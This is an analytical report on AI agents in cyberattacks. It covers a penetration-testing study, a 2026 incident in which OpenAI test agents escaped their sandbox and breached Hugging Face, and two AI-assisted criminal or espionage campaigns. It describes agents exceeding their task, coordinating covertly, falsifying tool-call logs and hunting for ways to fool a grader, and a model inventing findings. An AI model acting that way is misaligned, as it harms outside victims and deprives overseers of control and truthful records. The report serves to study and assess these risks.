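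Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten security professionals with AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, gave every participant a student's account and a Kali Linux machine. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that launches sub-agents against particular targets and a separate module that checks findings before submission. The professionals worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

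One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisor with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Participants earned points for each vulnerability based on its severity and how difficult it was to find and exploit. Those who confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it lost some of the difficulty points.

| Participant | Place | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points |
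|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but the score adds up separate vulnerabilities and rewards a chain only indirectly. Lin and colleagues noticed that the best professionals tended to use a first success to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted the finding and moved on. In one case it reported minor faults in a remote-control tool but missed a flaw in the same tool that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw, though ARTEMIS was at a disadvantage because it could not use graphical interfaces.

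It also had the advantage of running up to eight sub-agents at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. Both versions also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused its outdated encryption. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the other about $59, compared with roughly $60 for a professional.

The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It then found each of them at least once, so it could already carry out these attacks but had failed to spot them on its own.

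General-purpose agents did worse. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Incalmo, the layer of high-level commands that had greatly helped small models on simulated networks, stalled while surveying this network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid ordering of tasks. The result strengthens the suspicion that Incalmo's earlier success depended heavily on its designers' knowledge of the test networks, although one run is weak evidence.

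The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study did not measure stealth. Ten hours is short for work that usually takes a week or two. The team that built ARTEMIS also devised the scoring, and all the models date from 2025.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on its own models with the usual safeguards off. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environment and onto the public internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack it.

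In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts. The events in the table come from Wijk and colleagues and from OpenAI's August technical report.

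| Date | Recorded actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents reach the internet and set up a base on an outside machine |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Hugging Face's servers disclose files, then run the agents' commands |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents move between clusters and download private data |
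| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents use stolen keys on code repositories, and Hugging Face locks them out |

The agents began with credentials that other people had left in public, which gave them accounts that could upload data. They used flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, first to read files on its servers and then to run code there. After that, they relied mainly on stolen credentials and overly broad permissions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security training organisation, calls the techniques mundane and says what is new is an agent joining them from start to finish without supervision.

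OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on a total of 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and took full control of at least one production machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Less than 13 hours after the first command on one worker, the agents had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. On one cluster, this access only let them read an inventory, according to OpenAI's more detailed chronology, but on another they started a program with access to the whole underlying machine.

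The 17,600 actions are an imprecise measure of the attack's size. More than a quarter date from before 11 July, when the agents first got anything out of Hugging Face's own servers. The total also undercounts what any agents did by other routes, because Hugging Face recovered the actions from the outside machine the agents used as a base, and work done by other routes would have left few traces there.

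Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the recorded actions failed. Agents tried to open new accounts, and Hugging Face's checks rejected some of them as bots. They asked the owners of private datasets for access and often got no reply. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had taken over one worker could read that worker's own records, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. An agent loses little from such visible failures. The agents also ran all their destructive cloud commands as dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out, so the incident does not show how much damage they could have done.

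### How the agents shared what they found

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board on a shared internal service. About 700 took part in the attack. Most agents that used the board seem to have had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

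Agents used the board to build on each other's discoveries. The agent that found the exposed credentials posted them there. When it later got a server to disclose files, another agent repeated the attack and posted a working version, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. One agent stole a production credential, and agents in separate runs used it. By that evening, a few agents were coordinating the attack and assigning parts of it to others.

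Sharing progress can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has five hard steps and a single agent has a 1% chance of passing each. Working alone, an agent would complete the attack about once in ten billion tries, so 700 isolated agents would almost certainly all fail. If all 700 instead try every step, each starting from the furthest point any of them has reached, at least one passes a given step 99.9% of the time, and the group completes the attack about 99.6% of the time.

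Real agents gain less than this, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. The effect could still be very large, and tests that score one agent at a time miss it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts.

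Their evidence for this is substantial, but it depends on one of the two models that carried out the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to find the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The attack peaked on a Saturday, so this change suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

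Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

The attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, as the agents had not mentioned a shared deadline. Nobody has shown that a defender caused this. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone if those agents had kept running, or how well Hugging Face's defences would have held.

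OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July an outage led them to a compromised internal server. They took it offline, made changes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI did not detect the activity behind the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended, when an alert about the agents' behaviour in its own systems started an investigation.

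On 20 July the companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Until then, Hugging Face had not known whose model was behind the attack, and OpenAI, which knew its agents were misbehaving, had not known where they had been.

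### Comparing the accounts

The two companies agree on the main stages of the attack, which is reassuring because they saw different parts of it. Hugging Face had its own logs and those from the outside machine, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, adds a little outside support. It examines more than 500 files that the agents had staged in public repositories, and follows the same outline.

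Hugging Face described the attacker as a single agent. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), presents the campaign as one continuous operation. OpenAI's transcripts, however, showed many agents, several of them often pursuing the same lead. This difference affects estimates of ability because a single agent that did all this in a few days would be considerably more capable than any member of a group of 700 agents.

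Hugging Face reports in its summary that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and that public models and packages were unaffected. OpenAI adds that agents changed a private source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which triggered an automated test of the code. The proposal was closed without being merged, so this attempt on Hugging Face's software supply chain got as far as running code but changed nothing its customers use.

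Hugging Face and OpenAI both say the agents wanted to find the benchmark's solutions. The outside investigators disagree. They found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret value for any task. But the agents wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a value they had not earned, so they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader worked.

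OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed its objectives", but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack produced no results useful for deceiving the grader and that interest declined partly for this reason. The agents did obtain private benchmark files, so both accounts can be right if OpenAI means access to data. The attack is evidence that the agents could chain vulnerabilities, though it seems not to have helped them cheat the test.

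OpenAI set the period that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They did not examine how far the intrusion at Hugging Face went or check OpenAI's report.

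The transcripts are not entirely reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. Reports on attacks usually treat logs as the most solid evidence available, but logs are weaker evidence when agents can rewrite them.

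The SANS commentary raised a different doubt in July, warning that disclosures like this one can also advertise a powerful model and that readers should treat the claims as marketing until somebody outside confirmed them. The METR and Redwood investigation has since confirmed the agents' behaviour, though not the full extent of the damage. The commentary also points out that the agents ran without the safeguards of a public product. OpenAI later found in its own preliminary experiments that its production instructions and harness could cut the tendency of models to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. However, an attacker using a downloadable model would leave such instructions out.

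### A state-linked espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese state-sponsored. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests and split the attacks into tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

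Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to exploiting it, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the internal network, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review.

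People account for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time in these examples. The estimate of 10% to 20% must therefore be based on something other than time, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

Claude's share of the tactical work also doesn't show how much of the planning it did. The group had written its own software to track each attack and move it from one phase to the next, much as CheckMate does, and it relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude found and joined the pieces within each phase, but people designed the attack's overall structure. The case is closer to tests that give a model an elaborate harness than to tests that give it only a command line.

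Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the attackers got into about 10% to 20% of their targets. The report does not explain the failures, so readers cannot tell whether the other organisations had better defences, the operators lost interest or Anthropic closed the accounts first. It also names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that outsiders could use to check its claims.

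Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. It gave no sign of these errors, so the attackers had to check every result, which suggests that some of the human work was needed to correct the model.

### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's account of a criminal campaign contains far more about failure. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that a Russian-speaking person or small group took over more than 600 firewalls made by FortiGate, a widely used brand, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers looked for firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in FortiGate.

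The firewalls' settings contained further credentials and a map of the network behind them. The attackers used these to enter the internal networks of several organisations, take over the central account system and copy complete sets of password hashes. They then targeted the backup servers, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware. The chain ran across several machines and relied almost entirely on weak and stolen credentials.

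AWS does not say what percentage of the work people did, but they evidently did much more here than in the espionage campaign. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, draw up step-by-step plans and suggest what to try next, and then ran the attacks themselves. In one case they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach systems they could not get into.

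AWS found that the AI's commands were technically accurate, but that when the plan did not fit the target, the attackers could not fix a failed exploit or think of another way in. An agent would have seen the error message and could have tried something else, so having a person with limited skill between the model and the target probably wasted some of the model's ability.

The attackers largely failed against hardened targets. They noted that services were already patched, that the ports they needed were closed and that flaws did not apply to the victim's version of the software. They described the key systems of one organisation they had already broken into as "well-protected". They usually moved on to easier targets. AWS does not know how many firewalls they tried, so the 600 successes cannot be turned into a success rate.

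The models were the ones on sale in early 2026, months before Mythos Preview. Ordinary precautions, such as two-factor authentication and installing patches promptly, stopped this group. The same precautions would also make an attack harder for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its results on AISI's Zero Energy network suggest they might not be enough.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these incidents had a control, because nobody ran the espionage campaign or the firewall attacks with the same people and no AI. Scripts that scan the internet and guess passwords existed long before language models, so a competent criminal might have reached 600 firewalls without AI. AWS judges that attacks on this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team, but this is an informed opinion about the work of building the tools rather than a measurement.

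The number of failed attempts is also mostly unknown, because incident reports start from successful attacks. The public might never have heard about the Hugging Face intrusion if it had failed. The intrusion shows that a group of agents can combine exposed credentials, new flaws and movement between clusters on a defended production network, but not how often they would succeed. It is the only known attack of this scale, used hundreds of agents, and depended on an unreleased model.

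Which cases become public also depends on who can observe them. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so its reports would not include a spy who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware. They also leave out criminals whose intrusions nobody detects. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers and people who use commercial services.

The organisations that publish these reports also have interests in them. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same mixed incentives as when they report their own tests, and AWS follows its account with advice to use its security products. Hugging Face advises companies to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. This is sound advice given its experience, but it also benefits Hugging Face, which distributes such models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants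 outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents. The work by Wijk and colleagues shows that outside investigation is valuable but still depends heavily on the company's cooperation.

Details of failures are rarer than details of successes, and the best ones became public by accident. AWS learned that the firewall group had encountered closed ports and patched services only because the attackers left their notes unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.
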